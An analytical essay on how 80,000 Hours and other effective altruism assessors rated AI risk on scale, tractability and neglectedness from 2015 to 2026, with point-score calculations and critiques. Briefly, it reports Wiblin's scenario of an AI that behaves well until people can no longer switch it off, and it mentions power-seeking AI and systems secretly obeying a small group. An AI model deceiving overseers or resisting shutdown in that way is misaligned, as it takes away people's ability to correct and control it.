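# How Published Assessments Have Rated AI Risk on Scale, Tractability and Neglectedness, 2015–2026

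## The three criteria and how they become a rating

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, in the worst case an existential one, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI safety is the technical and political work meant to make this less likely. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Since the mid-2010s, a few organisations in and around the movement have published judgments of how pressing AI risk is compared with problems such as malaria, factory farming and climate change. They judge each problem on its scale (how large it is), its tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and its neglectedness (how little effort it already receives).

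Four of these assessors produced most of the published assessments. 80,000 Hours advises people choosing a career. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, makes grants and advises other philanthropists. Founders Pledge does research for a community of more than 2,300 entrepreneurs who have pledged to give. Giving What We Can advises individual donors and bases its recommendations on research by charity evaluators.

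### One more dollar, one more person

Donors and job-seekers consult these assessments to learn where one more dollar or year of work would do the most good, which depends on more than the size of a problem. In *Strategic Cause Selection*, Coefficient Giving compares cancer with tuberculosis. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people but attracts about a hundred times as much research money, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. An extra dollar may therefore do more good if spent on tuberculosis, even though cancer is the larger problem.

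According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the three criteria around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness, and "importance" is Open Philanthropy's word for scale. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the criteria a quantitative form. 80,000 Hours adopted it and defines the criteria in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which Robert Wiblin first published in April 2016. Scale is how much better the world would be without the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the remaining problem that doubling direct effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few people and how little money already go to the problem, so a higher rating means fewer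 resources.

Written as ratios, the three terms fit together:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar) = good done ÷ extra person or dollar

The percentages cancel, leaving the quantity the donor wanted. 80,000 Hours splits that quantity into parts because it is hard to estimate directly, while each part allows at least a rough guess.

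The formula measures tractability per doubling of resources, which assumes diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar achieves less. Cotton-Barratt argued that every doubling of total resources should yield about the same benefit in a field with many separate problems, if their difficulties span several orders of magnitude and have little to do with their benefits. If that holds, a field with $10 billion a year needs another $10 billion to make the progress that a field with $1 billion makes with another $1 billion, so each dollar achieves a tenth as much. The approximation is weakest near the beginning and end of a field. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter of its 2026 career guide, also says that returns may increase while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. AI safety was a young field when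 the ratings began, so the caveat applies especially to the early ratings.

### The point score

Problems differ so much on these criteria that ordinary numbers become unwieldy. 80,000 Hours gives the example of global health, with about $300 billion a year, and factory farming, with under $100 million. It therefore rates on a logarithmic scale, in which two points stand for a factor of ten and a single point for a factor of about three. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so adding the three scores does the same job as multiplying the three quantities. The rows of the rubric that matter for AI risk are these:

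| Criterion | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 16 | Solving the problem is worth a 10% cut in extinction risk |
| Scale | 14 | Solving the problem is worth a 1% cut in extinction risk |
| Neglectedness | 8 | $10 million a year, or 100 full-time staff |
| Neglectedness | 6 | $100 million a year, or 1,000 full-time staff |
| Neglectedness | 4 | $1 billion a year, or 10,000 full-time staff |
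| Tractability | 6 | Doubling direct effort solves 10% of the problem |
| Tractability | 4 | Doubling direct effort solves 1% of the problem |

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people are working on a problem. Solving it would cut extinction risk by 1%, and doubling the effort would solve 1% of it. The problem scores 14 for scale, 6 for neglectedness and 4 for tractability, a total of 24. One extra person would increase the effort by a thousandth and so solve roughly a thousandth of 1% of the problem, lowering extinction risk by about one part in ten million. 80,000 Hours' conversion table gives the same figure for a total of 24, but 80,000 Hours calls such conversions extremely approximate and prefers to use the totals only for comparing problems.

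The scale score, which can make up much of a high total, depends on a moral judgment. The rubric gives 14 points both for a 1% cut in extinction risk and for saving a billion years of healthy life every year, so it treats the two as equally good. 80,000 Hours takes a longtermist view, on which effects on future generations matter most, and it concedes that it does not fully explain its exchange rates between such outcomes. A reader who gives future people less weight would score the same facts lower. Tractability is scored by expected value, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem earns the same 6 points as the certainty of solving a tenth of it.

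The rubric scores neglectedness separately for money and staff and uses the lower score, since that is where most of the resources are. A field with $100 million a year and 100 full-time workers gets 6 for its budget and 8 for its staff, so its rating is 6. (80,000 Hours' own example mistakenly gives a problem with $10 billion a year a score of 4, but the score in its table is 2.) 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a thorough search has shown otherwise.

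Tractability is usually the hardest criterion to score because it requires a forecast, while neglectedness requires a count. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) gives a reason to think that a bad forecast has a limited effect on the score. In its model, tractability equals p ÷ ln(y/z), where z is the total spent so far and p is the chance of a solution by the time spending reaches y. Suppose a rater assumes an even chance of success by the time spending has grown a hundredfold. If spending actually has to grow ten-thousandfold for the same chance, tractability only halves, which lowers the score by well under one point. Cotton-Barratt makes exceptions for problems that are probably impossible and problems that nobody could solve soon at any level of spending. Someone who thinks that useful work on AI risk cannot begin until the dangerous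 systems exist is claiming the second exception, and would be right to lower the tractability score by far more than a point or two.

The scores for each criterion involve so much guesswork that small differences between totals mean little. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when two problems are four or more points apart, but regards a gap of three points or fewer as closer to a toss-up, even though three points nominally mean that one problem is about 30 times better to work on. Some scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, but 80,000 Hours does not believe that real differences are so large.

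### What counts as effort, and what counts as the problem

The neglectedness score counts only direct effort, meaning work intended to solve the problem. 80,000 Hours had earlier tried to include indirect effort, which helps by accident, but dropped it as impractical in a February 2017 notice titled *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. Leaving out indirect effort looks like a serious bias. For example, very few institutes study the causes of ageing, but biomedical research as a whole is enormous and probably produces most of the progress against ageing. Counting only those institutes makes the problem look almost untouched.

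80,000 Hours replies that the tractability score corrects for leaving indirect work out of neglectedness. Where indirect work does most of the good, other groups have already tried many of the promising approaches, and doubling the small amount of direct work solves little. A low tractability score then offsets the high neglectedness score, and the total is about right. This works only if the assessor remembers to lower the tractability score. In AI, a company that makes its models follow instructions more reliably because customers will pay for it may be reducing the risk by accident. An assessor who doesn't count that work, and then estimates tractability as if only the intentional researchers were working on the problem, will overrate it.

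Grantmakers also have to decide which spending to count. Emily Oehlsen, then Open Philanthropy's managing director, writes in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (2024) that the organization counts "relevant" spending, meaning money that targets the same problem through channels it might fund itself. It typically leaves out private investment and basic research. She adds that the term is hard to define precisely.

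A rating depends as much on how the problem is defined as on which efforts are counted. Malaria will look more pressing than global health, 80,000 Hours notes, because it is an especially promising part of global health, and someone with a motive could raise or lower a problem's rating by redefining it. Dividing a problem into ten equal parts, each with a tenth of the harm and a tenth of the money, lowers each part's scale score by two points and raises its neglectedness score by two, so the total does not change. A part rates higher than the whole only if it is better than the average part, which it usually is when somebody has singled it out for attention. The error is to combine the scale of the broad problem with the neglectedness of the narrow one, which in this example adds two unjustified points, equivalent to a factor of ten.

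Counts of the people working on AI risk vary widely with how the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend and keeping them in check. The 80,000 Hours list of pressing problems estimates that fewer than 10,000 work on reducing AI risks of all kinds. On the staff column, the first count scores a 6 and the second just above a 4. The problem categories also change over time. In 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* folded nuclear weapons into great power conflict, and the organization's current list divides AI into several problems, including loss of control and AI-enabled seizures of power. Comparing an early rating with a later one therefore requires checking that both cover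 the same problem.

### Ratings in words

80,000 Hours is the only assessor known to have published points for AI risk as a whole. The others rate in words, often by comparison. Giving What We Can's *Cause areas* rates reducing global catastrophic risks, including those from AI, as far ahead of global health and animal welfare in scale, highly neglected relative to what is at stake, and much less tractable than the other two causes. Founders Pledge's *Our methodology* describes tractability as whether proven or plausible ways to solve a problem exist, and neglectedness as how well funded the problem is, but gives no rating scale for either.

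Verbal ratings cannot be added up as points can. EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that 80,000 Hours concluded from its points that AI risk was over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, a gap of more than six points. A reader could get such a figure from "highly neglected" and "much less tractable" only by inventing numbers for them. Verbal ratings are also harder to check. When a field's budget grows tenfold, its neglectedness score has to fall by two points, and anyone with the budget figures can see whether it did. After the same growth, an assessor can go on calling the field "highly neglected" without having to defend the phrase.

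A verbal rating of tractability may not measure the same thing as the point score. Coefficient Giving looks for clear ways that additional money could drive results, and doesn't mention a doubling of resources. A field where few people have tried anything may pass that test easily because the cheap opportunities are still there, and its emptiness then counts as both tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours gives avoiding this kind of double counting as a reason for having a quantitative version. The weights also differ. In the point score, a factor of ten is worth two points on any criterion, whereas Coefficient Giving has come to put significantly more weight on importance over the past decade and somewhat less on tractability, which it found difficult to predict.

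Still, the looser language has some merit. Oehlsen treats the three criteria as proxies for cost-effectiveness, which 80,000 Hours' formula also targets, for use when a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone. She finds that many candidate causes fall in "a vague, middling range" of tractability and are hard to tell apart. With a rubric, the assessor must still choose between a 4 and a 6 for these causes, and the choice changes the result by a factor of ten.

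## 80,000 Hours' point score for AI risk, 2016–2017

The one known point score for AI risk as a whole appears in a problem profile, 80,000 Hours' name for its guide to a single problem. Robert Wiblin published the profile in 2017 as *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, and the news site American Security Today reprinted it in full. Wiblin put AI risk in the first tier of problems to work on and gave it 27 points out of a possible 36:

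| Criterion | Score | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 of 16 | A 1–10% risk of a serious catastrophe caused by machine intelligence within 100 years |
| Neglectedness | 8 of 12 | $10 million of funding a year |
| Tractability | 4 of 8 | Doubling the effort would reduce the risk by about 1% |

80,000 Hours spoke to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford professor who wrote *Superintelligence*; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the field's largest donors; Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and several other researchers. Most of the people Wiblin names already worked on the problem or funded that work, so they knew the subject well but had also already decided that it mattered.

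### From 27 points to one extra person

A scale score of 15 lies halfway between the rubric's rows for a 1% and a 10% cut in extinction risk. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point is about 3.16%. Doubling the effort would remove 1% of that risk, bringing it down to about 3.13%. In 2017 a doubling meant adding roughly 100 people, so each of them accounts for a hundredth of the reduction:

3.16% × 1% × 1/100 ≈ 0.0003%

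One extra person therefore lowers the risk by about 0.0003 percentage points, or three in a million. If the catastrophe killed all 7.5 billion people then alive, this reduction would be equivalent to preventing about 24,000 deaths.

The result agrees with 80,000 Hours' conversion table, where 28 points mean a cut of 0.001% per extra person and 24 points mean 0.00001%, so 27 points mean about 0.0003%. This confirms that the scores fit the rubric, but it is no evidence that the inputs are right, because the table repeats the same multiplication. The table also doesn't include how long the extra person works. Since the neglectedness score counts yearly spending, the natural reading is that the person stays in the field rather than leaving after a year.

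The rubric treats 100 staff and $10 million a year as equivalent, which implies that an extra $100,000 a year does as much good as one extra person. But Wiblin describes a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers, with some funding gaps at less conventional groups that couldn't get academic grants, such as Soares's institute. So a capable researcher probably did more good than the score implies, and an ordinary donation probably did less.

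### One count and two guesses

Only the neglectedness score is based on a count. Wiblin expected global spending on the safe development of AI to reach $9 million in 2017, up from $3 million in 2015, and put the number of people working on it at fewer than 100. Either figure gives a score of about 8. If the budget estimate were wrong by half, the score would change by well under one point. Spending of $3 million corresponds to a score of 9, so the tripling of funds in two years had already lowered the score by a point.

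The scale score is a guess, since Wiblin presents the 1–10% range as an estimate and gives no calculation for it. The nearest evidence in the profile is a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer scientists, of whom 29 replied. More than half of those 29 saw a greater than 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person by 2050. That makes powerful AI this century plausible, but doesn't show how likely it is to end in disaster.

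For that step Wiblin argues that a machine pursues the goal its designers gave it, and that a superintelligent machine could find a disastrous way to achieve almost any goal researchers have proposed. He imagines a system told to reduce cancer rates. It develops a popular preventive drug that kills everyone who took it years later, because people who die young don't get cancer. People could not simply switch such a system off, because it would behave well until it was sure they could no longer do so. An argument of this kind can establish that a catastrophe is possible, but not that its probability is 3% rather than 0.1%.

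Wiblin also describes the views of people who thought the risk was lower. The economist Robin Hanson expected machines to overtake humans gradually and in many places at once, so that no single actor would become powerful enough to cause a global disaster. Holden Karnofsky had argued in 2012 that people could build AI systems as passive tools, which would be easier to control, though he later changed his mind and came to represent one of the field's main funders. Wiblin says that 80,000 Hours mostly agreed with the more worried side, but he does not say how much weight it gave the sceptics' views in its estimate.

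A broad definition of the risk may also have raised the score. The rubric awards points for reducing the risk of extinction, or for an equivalent gain in the expected value of the future. Wiblin instead estimates the risk of a "serious catastrophe", which could include disasters that humanity recovers from. If only one in ten such catastrophes were existential, the scale score would fall from 15 to 13.

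The tractability score is the least well supported. When a problem needs new techniques, 80,000 Hours assigns this score by judgment, ideally after surveying experts. Wiblin reports no survey and concedes that nobody knew how fast progress could be. He argues for a reasonable score because recent technical research had given a clearer picture of how intelligent systems go wrong. He adds that researchers had begun to publish on strategic questions, including arms races and the effects of sharing research openly, and that so little was in print that a single paper could make a large contribution.

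Wiblin adds that quick progress was likely because so few people had yet tried, and the easiest discoveries were still available. But the shortage of people was already the reason for AI risk's high neglectedness score. He doesn't explain how he weighed his reasons, so readers can't tell whether the tractability score of 4 counts the shortage again.

Some critics thought it was too early to work on the problem. If human-level AI were centuries away, its builders might use entirely different methods and have no use for present research. Wiblin answers that expert surveys gave perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, which was enough to justify starting. Even with 50 years to go, the solution might need insights that have to come one after another, and a community of researchers takes time to build. The time needed to build that community is a reason to start early even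 if the early research proves useless, though the 1% would then have to come from the community's later work.

### The 2016 list

AI risk was already at the top of 80,000 Hours' list in 2016. EA Concepts describes a ranking of ten areas, with health in the developing world at the bottom. 80,000 Hours recommended three outright: AI risk, promoting effective altruism, and research into which problems deserve priority. The other seven were only "sometimes recommended". *Top Problems in the World That Can Be Solved*, by the anti-poverty organisation The Borgen Project, describes a version with 11 problems, which also put AI first and included biosecurity and climate change.

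These summaries give AI's position but not its individual scores. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, plotted 80,000 Hours' table as a three-dimensional chart in *Best problems to work on?*, but did not write out the numbers. He ranked the risks to humanity's survival differently, putting nuclear war first, then biotechnology, then AI, although he thought AI might come first for research groups like his own, which could do something about its neglect.

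Even with the 2016 points for AI, a comparison with the 2017 score would mean little because 80,000 Hours changed its scoring rules in between. Until then, it had rated tractability on a qualitative scale, without asking what share of the problem would be solved by doubling the resources spent on it. In February 2017, it announced that it had also lowered the value it assigned to economic growth in rich countries and added a separate measure for growth in poor ones.

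The same notice announced a decision to stop counting indirect effort, which could only make AI safety look more neglected. Growing budgets made it look less neglected. 80,000 Hours had put total funding at "well under $10 million a year" in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*, which announced an earlier AI profile, apparently in spring 2016. A year later the figure was close to $10 million. The score could therefore have risen or fallen between the two years without any change in how serious 80,000 Hours thought the risk was.

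### AI risk beside the other problems

80,000 Hours has since removed the points from its profiles, but three of them, *Global health*, *Smoking in the developing world* and *Land use reform*, still give figures for scale and spending. In the table below, only the AI row contains scores that 80,000 Hours published in a profile. The points in the other rows come from applying the rubric to the figures in the current profiles. 80,000 Hours may have updated some of those figures since 2017.

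| Problem | Size | Scale | Yearly spending | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 1–10% risk of catastrophe | 15 | $10 million | 8 | 4 |
| Health in poor countries | 200–500 million healthy years lost a year | about 13 | $300 billion | 0 | "highly tractable" |
| Smoking in developing countries | 100 million healthy years lost a year | 12 | $100 million to $1 billion | 4 to 6 | "quite intractable" |
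| Land use reform in US cities | $100 billion of output | 8 | at least $100 million | 6 at most | strong opposition, but expert support |

The spending figures vary in reliability. The land use reform profile lists annual spending of at least $100 million in its main text but over $10 million in a footnote, a difference of two points in the score. All three comparison profiles are also "exploratory", meaning they are based on less in-depth research than the "medium-depth" AI profile.

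The table is enough to reproduce the reported gap between AI and health in poor countries. If health got the full 8 points for tractability, meaning that doubling the money would solve the entire problem, its total would be 21. That is six points behind AI, which represents a factor of a thousand. Any lower tractability score would widen the gap.

Most of AI's lead came from neglectedness, and on these figures it would not have ranked first without its tiny budget. Health in poor countries received about 30,000 times as much money as AI safety, so it scored eight points lower on neglectedness, while AI scored only two points higher on scale. The rubric suggests that scale was not AI's main advantage over other threats to humanity's survival either. Its example of a problem worth 16 points on scale is eliminating the risks of both nuclear war and pandemics, so 80,000 Hours rated those two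 together as a larger problem than AI.

Comparing whole fields also understates the best health programmes. If another $300 billion a year solved the entire health problem, each healthy year would cost between $600 and $1,500. According to 80,000 Hours, basic treatments can mostly provide a healthy year for under $1,000, and a few can for less than $100. For AI, the conversion table equates 27 points with roughly 300,000 healthy years annually per extra person. At $100,000 a person, a healthy year costs about 30 cents, so AI work is about 300 times as cost-effective as the $100 treatments, for a donor who can find them. That gap is still enormous, but the 30-cent figure depends on two guesses and on 80,000 Hours' conversion rate between extinction risk and healthy years.

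Readers who disagreed with the assumptions could take a six-question quiz to see how the ranking changed. They could, for example, vary the weight given to future generations or animals, which changes the scale score but not the scores for tractability and neglectedness.

AI's score can fall a lot for someone who counts only the people a catastrophe would kill, and not the generations that would never exist. A 3.16% risk of killing 7.5 billion people comes to about 2.4 million expected deaths a year over a century. If each victim loses 40 healthy years, about 95 million are lost each year, which scores 12. AI's total falls to 24, three points above the most generous score for health, and 80,000 Hours regards a gap that small as closer to a toss-up.

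### Sadoff's objection

Rachel Sadoff, a Harvard undergraduate whose subjects included global health policy, criticized the score in 2020 in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*. Sadoff mainly objected that 80,000 Hours gave no source or explanation for its estimate of up to a 10% chance of a serious catastrophe, and that a speculative threat had therefore outranked suffering that people could see and relieve. Sadoff also claimed that 80,000 Hours had not quantified a speculative risk for any other problem on its list, which seems inconsistent with the rubric's own example of nuclear war and pandemics.

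The complaint about the 10% is fair, but AI could still rank ahead of health with a much lower figure. If the true risk were 0.1%, the scale score would drop from 15 to 12, and AI would still lead by at least three points. The risk would have to be about one in 30,000 for the two to score equally. The lead is less secure if tractability is also in doubt, because the errors multiply. If the risk were 0.1% and doubling the effort would remove only 0.03% of it, AI would only tie with health's highest score. Neither figure is outlandish, and Wiblin offers no data to rule them out.

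Wiblin defended acting under uncertainty by comparing it to buying fire insurance, which people sensibly do without knowing there will be a fire. The comparison is an answer to people who want proof before anyone spends anything, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend, or whether to spend it on AI before malaria. Insurers price fire cover using long records of fires, and no such record exists for superintelligent machines.

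Sadoff replied that paying for this insurance also has victims, because choosing AI over the fight against tuberculosis indirectly kills three people each minute. The money does have other uses, and the point score is meant to compare them. But three deaths a minute add up to nearly 1.6 million a year, and $9 million could not have prevented that many. At the costs 80,000 Hours gives for basic health care, the money would have bought between 9,000 and 90,000 years of healthy life, which should be weighed against whatever the AI work achieved.

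Sadoff reports a neglectedness score of 7 out of 10, but the score in the profile is 8 out of 12. The profile is almost certainly right, because the rubric's neglectedness scale runs to 12 and a score of 7 would mean about $30 million a year, whereas Sadoff quotes the same $9 million as Wiblin. The error does not affect Sadoff's argument that spending 100 times as much on developing AI does not prove that $9 million is too little for safety. That argument is correct, but it does not undermine the score, which is based on the safety budget alone.

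Sadoff also considered a 1% reduction in the risk negligible and called the problem "utterly unsolvable". Yet under the rubric, a 1% reduction is the expected result of doubling funding, which in 2017 cost only another $10 million a year. If Wiblin's inputs were right, spending that extra amount every year for a century would cost $1 billion and prevent about 2.4 million expected deaths, at roughly $400 each. A more serious problem is that nobody could check the 1% figure. Funding had tripled between 2015 and 2017, which is more than one and a half doublings, so by Wiblin's estimate the risk should already have fallen by about 1.6% of its size. No one could have detected that change, because the risk was known only to lie between 1% and 10%.

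## 80,000 Hours' move from points to words, 2018–2026

80,000 Hours used to describe each problem twice, once in points and once in a short phrase for each criterion. On the EA Forum, OmariZi, a reader of the site, copied out the phrases for three problems and asked how they could produce the published order:

| Problem | Priority | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | top | very large | somewhat neglected | moderately tractable |
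| Nuclear security | second-highest | large | not very neglected | somewhat to moderately tractable |
| Factory farming | lower | large | moderately neglected | moderately tractable |

Factory farming equals or beats nuclear security on every criterion in these verbal ratings, yet 80,000 Hours ranked it lower. OmariZi suspected that the ranking reflected an unstated judgment about long-term value. Ben, a staff member, replied that the ranking was partly an overall judgment call and that readers also needed the numerical version. AI and factory farming scored about the same number of points for neglectedness and tractability, but AI's scale was 100 to 1,000 times larger, mainly because AI could contribute to existential risk. Ben could still refer to a numerical summary for AI, so the exchange probably took place between 2017 and August 2022, when 80,000 Hours published a new AI profile without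 one.

A factor of 100 to 1,000 equals four to six points, and 80,000 Hours was reasonably confident in a ranking once the gap reached four points. In words, the same factor was the difference between "very large" and "large", so someone who read only the phrases would have seen the two ratings as nearly equal.

### Hilton's 2022 profile

Benjamin Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022) put the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI within the next 100 years at around 10%. Hilton based this on other people's estimates and was open to the views of experts who put the risk as low as 0.5% or much higher than 50%. In 2020, about $50 million went to reducing the worst risks. About 300 people worked on them directly, two-thirds of them in technical research. Hilton called the problem "moderately tractable" but was highly uncertain, because progress seemed hard while the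 field was very young and offered many avenues for research. The field's youth counted towards both neglectedness and tractability, as it had in 2017.

The later profile put the risk higher than Wiblin's 2017 profile did and defined it more narrowly, as an existential catastrophe rather than a "serious catastrophe". On the 2017 rubric, a 10% risk of extinction scores 16 for scale, one point more than Wiblin gave. A budget of $50 million scores about 6.6 for neglectedness, down from 8. The total would have stayed close to 27 if "moderately tractable" still meant a score of 4, but readers can't check this from the profile.

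The figure of 300 people came from AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. For each organisation, Hilton estimated the share of listed employees who worked directly on existential risk from AI. The database might have missed people, counted some twice or included some who had left, so Hilton gave a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. That interval spans more than two points in the rubric's staff column.

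One reader asked how the number could be so low after AI had topped the effective altruism agenda for most of a decade. Hilton answered that the strict definition left out people still in training and even Hilton's own work on the profile. Hilton also mentioned a shortage of experienced researchers to mentor newcomers. Such a shortage reduces what an extra newcomer can achieve, even though a low headcount makes that person look especially valuable.

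Hilton also compared the $50 million safety budget with spending on more capable AI, which might have been anywhere from $1 billion to $340 billion a year. According to the profile, even the lowest figure was around 100 times the safety budget, but it is only 20 times as large. The mistake exaggerates the contrast but does not affect the neglectedness rating.

Readers disagreed with the tractability rating from both sides. Sjlver argued that some safety research could increase the risk. For example, interpretability research, which examines how AI models produce their outputs, might give companies enough confidence to deploy powerful systems sooner. Arden Koehler, the website director at 80,000 Hours, replied that people who try to reduce a risk should reduce it on average, but she agreed that the difficulty of telling what works makes the problem less tractable. Another reader, weeatquince,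 found the profile too gloomy about policy. Hilton had written that it was too early to know which policies would be useful, but also that keeping an advanced AI in an isolated test environment until people were confident it was safe would help tremendously. This was already a policy, weeatquince argued, and the US government could put it into the guidance it was then drafting. "Moderately tractable" is loose enough that 80,000 Hours could keep it without deciding whether either objection was worth a point, as a score would have required.

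### Why 80,000 Hours dropped the points

Koehler explained the change in a later forum discussion, some time before the list was revised in June 2025. Vasco Grilo, who writes on the forum, had asked how 80,000 Hours produced its rankings. Koehler said the numbers were dropped because the rough calculations behind them had not been shaping the staff's views and because the results looked more precise than they were.

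Koehler wrote that 80,000 Hours still ranks problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness, but has no formula for combining people's views. Staff and outside advisers give their personal rankings in surveys, which 80,000 Hours does not publish, and the staff discuss the list continually. One person then decides the order. Koehler held that role at the time, and she acknowledged that her views would probably have an outsized influence, though she tried to produce a list that the whole organisation could support. 80,000 Hours then had only two research staff.

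She also started from the previous list and adjusted it as new evidence came in. That list reflected earlier research and the views of people such as Wiblin, so the abandoned points may still affect the ranking indirectly. More often than not, 80,000 Hours moved a problem up or down without first redoing its profile, so the profile may contain nothing new to explain the move.

Grilo pointed out that the old system was already a weighted-factor model, since it added up the logarithms of the three criteria with equal weights. If other considerations were really driving the staff's views, Grilo suggested building a model from those instead. Grilo also recommended trying a formal method for combining the advisers' rankings, as forecasting groups do, but knew of no research on whether formal methods do better when there are only a few forecasts to combine. Koehler was unsure that a new model should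 be a priority for such a small team, and guessed that it would again suggest too much precision. But she agreed that the three criteria substantially drove the staff's views.

Grilo's model would have shown readers how much weight the staff gave to, for instance, the previous list or the advisers' opinions, but it would also have had a drawback that neither of them mentioned. The old total weighted its factors equally, so it estimated the good done by one extra person or dollar. A model with other weights might describe the staff's thinking more faithfully, but its total would no longer estimate anything beyond their own views.

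If the points had little influence on the ranking, removing them was more honest than letting readers think the order was calculated. The complaint about precision is also fair for scale and tractability, but much weaker for neglectedness, which starts from a count. Hilton published that count with an interval of 100 to 1,500 people, which made the uncertainty clear, and 80,000 Hours could have converted the interval into a range of points.

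Without points, a reader can also miss a change of mind, because a verbal rating such as "very large" can stay the same when the view behind it changes. In the same discussion, a university teacher criticised longtermist estimates on the grounds that preventing a catastrophe now secures a vast future only if the risk then stays low for a very long time. Koehler replied that the staff had discussed this argument. She herself thought that reducing existential risk was still very valuable, but that its value was probably not "astronomical". Under the old rubric, such a view might have changed the exchange rate between extinction risk and years of healthy life, and therefore AI's lead over global health.

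### The 2025 profile: more people, no score

In July 2025 Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi replaced Hilton's profile with 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, which has since been revised at least once. The problem kept its "highest priority" label, but the new profile has neither the box that rated scale, neglectedness and tractability separately nor Hilton's 10% risk estimate. Fenwick and Qureshi write that they are very uncertain how likely an existential catastrophe is, and they quote a wide range of outside estimates. They think recent progress in AI has probably raised the risk, but give no figure for the earlier or current level. They write that even a 1% chance of human extinction would be worth taking very seriously, though a 1% risk would score two points lower for scale than Hilton's 10%.

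80,000 Hours estimates that a few thousand people now work on major AI risks, though not all of them on power-seeking AI. This is well above a 2025 count of 1,100, which it considers too low because the count covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. To show how small the field is, it cites the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees. The field is small by that comparison, but Hilton's figure of 300 people was at most a tenth of the charity's staff, and the new estimate is about equal to it.

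Qureshi also wrote a broader article on all the major risks from advanced AI, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which came out in February 2026. Side by side, the successive versions look like this:

| Version | Risk | People | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 profile | 1–10%, serious catastrophe | under 100 | 8 of 12 | 4 of 8 |
| Phrases OmariZi copied | "very large impact" | not given | "somewhat neglected" | "moderately tractable" |
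| 2022 profile | about 10%, existential catastrophe | about 300 | "very neglected" | "moderately tractable" |
| 2025 profile | no estimate of its own | a few thousand | "neglected" | "tractable" |
| 2026 article | no estimate of its own | a few thousand | "severely neglected" | "tractable" |

The field grew more than tenfold between 2017 and 2026, while 80,000 Hours went from calling AI risk "somewhat" neglected to calling it "severely" neglected. The wording could have changed without anyone there deciding that AI risk had become more neglected, because the words have no fixed meaning and each writer can choose a different one without contradicting the last. In the staff column of the old points scale, growth from 100 people to 3,000 lowers the score by three points, meaning that one more person makes about a thirtieth as much difference as before, other things being equal.

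Readers can still see that neglectedness has fallen by comparing the headcounts that 80,000 Hours continues to publish, rather than its adjectives, with some allowance for the broader definitions in the later counts. In Qureshi's article, "severely neglected" means neglected compared with many other world problems, such as environmental protection and public health. By that standard, the field could grow several times over and still be "severely neglected", although each new person would make much less difference.

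80,000 Hours' tractability rating changed from "moderately tractable" to "tractable" between 2022 and 2025, but readers can't tell whether this reflects a real improvement or just a shorter heading. Fenwick and Qureshi describe many approaches to the problem, including methods for supervising AI systems smarter than their supervisors, hidden traps that expose a misbehaving model, and laws that make companies liable for dangerous models. They also report that most AI researchers in a 2023 survey thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. The number of approaches suggests that new people would have something to do, but not how much of the risk they would remove.

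They also argue that, given the stakes, many more people should work on the problem even if the chance of success is low. This argument is sound for the total, because a large enough scale can make up for low tractability, but it doesn't justify a higher rating for tractability itself. Sjlver's worry now appears in a note, where Fenwick and Qureshi accept that some safety techniques make AI more useful as well as safer, and so may speed up its development. They do not say whether this lowered their view of tractability.

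Qureshi's 2026 article gives a more general reason for optimism: humans choose how to design and deploy AI, so they have some influence over the outcome. But most of that influence belongs to companies and governments, whose incentives, as Qureshi points out, do not necessarily favour safety. A tractability rating, however, should depend on whether an additional researcher or policy adviser could change their decisions.

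### One risk becomes several

On 26 June 2025, a few weeks before the new profile, 80,000 Hours redefined the AI problems on its list. "Risks from artificial intelligence" had been the top entry since 2016, but 80,000 Hours explained that its profile had mainly covered AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. It kept that problem on the list as power-seeking AI. Near the top, it added AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses advanced AI to take control, perhaps permanently, for example by training systems that seem to serve the public but secretly obey someone else. The site's menu now calls this problem extreme power concentration.

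80,000 Hours lists other AI problems as emerging priorities, including catastrophic misuse of AI, the moral status of digital minds, and gradual disempowerment, in which competition pushes people to hand over control to AI a little at a time. It regards these as more speculative, but thinks they could be the best option for people especially well placed to work on them.

The same revision removed building effective altruism and research into global priorities from the list, although their ratings had not fallen. These two areas had shared the top recommendation with AI risk in 2016. 80,000 Hours still considers them very important but found them hard to rank against the problems they are supposed to help solve.

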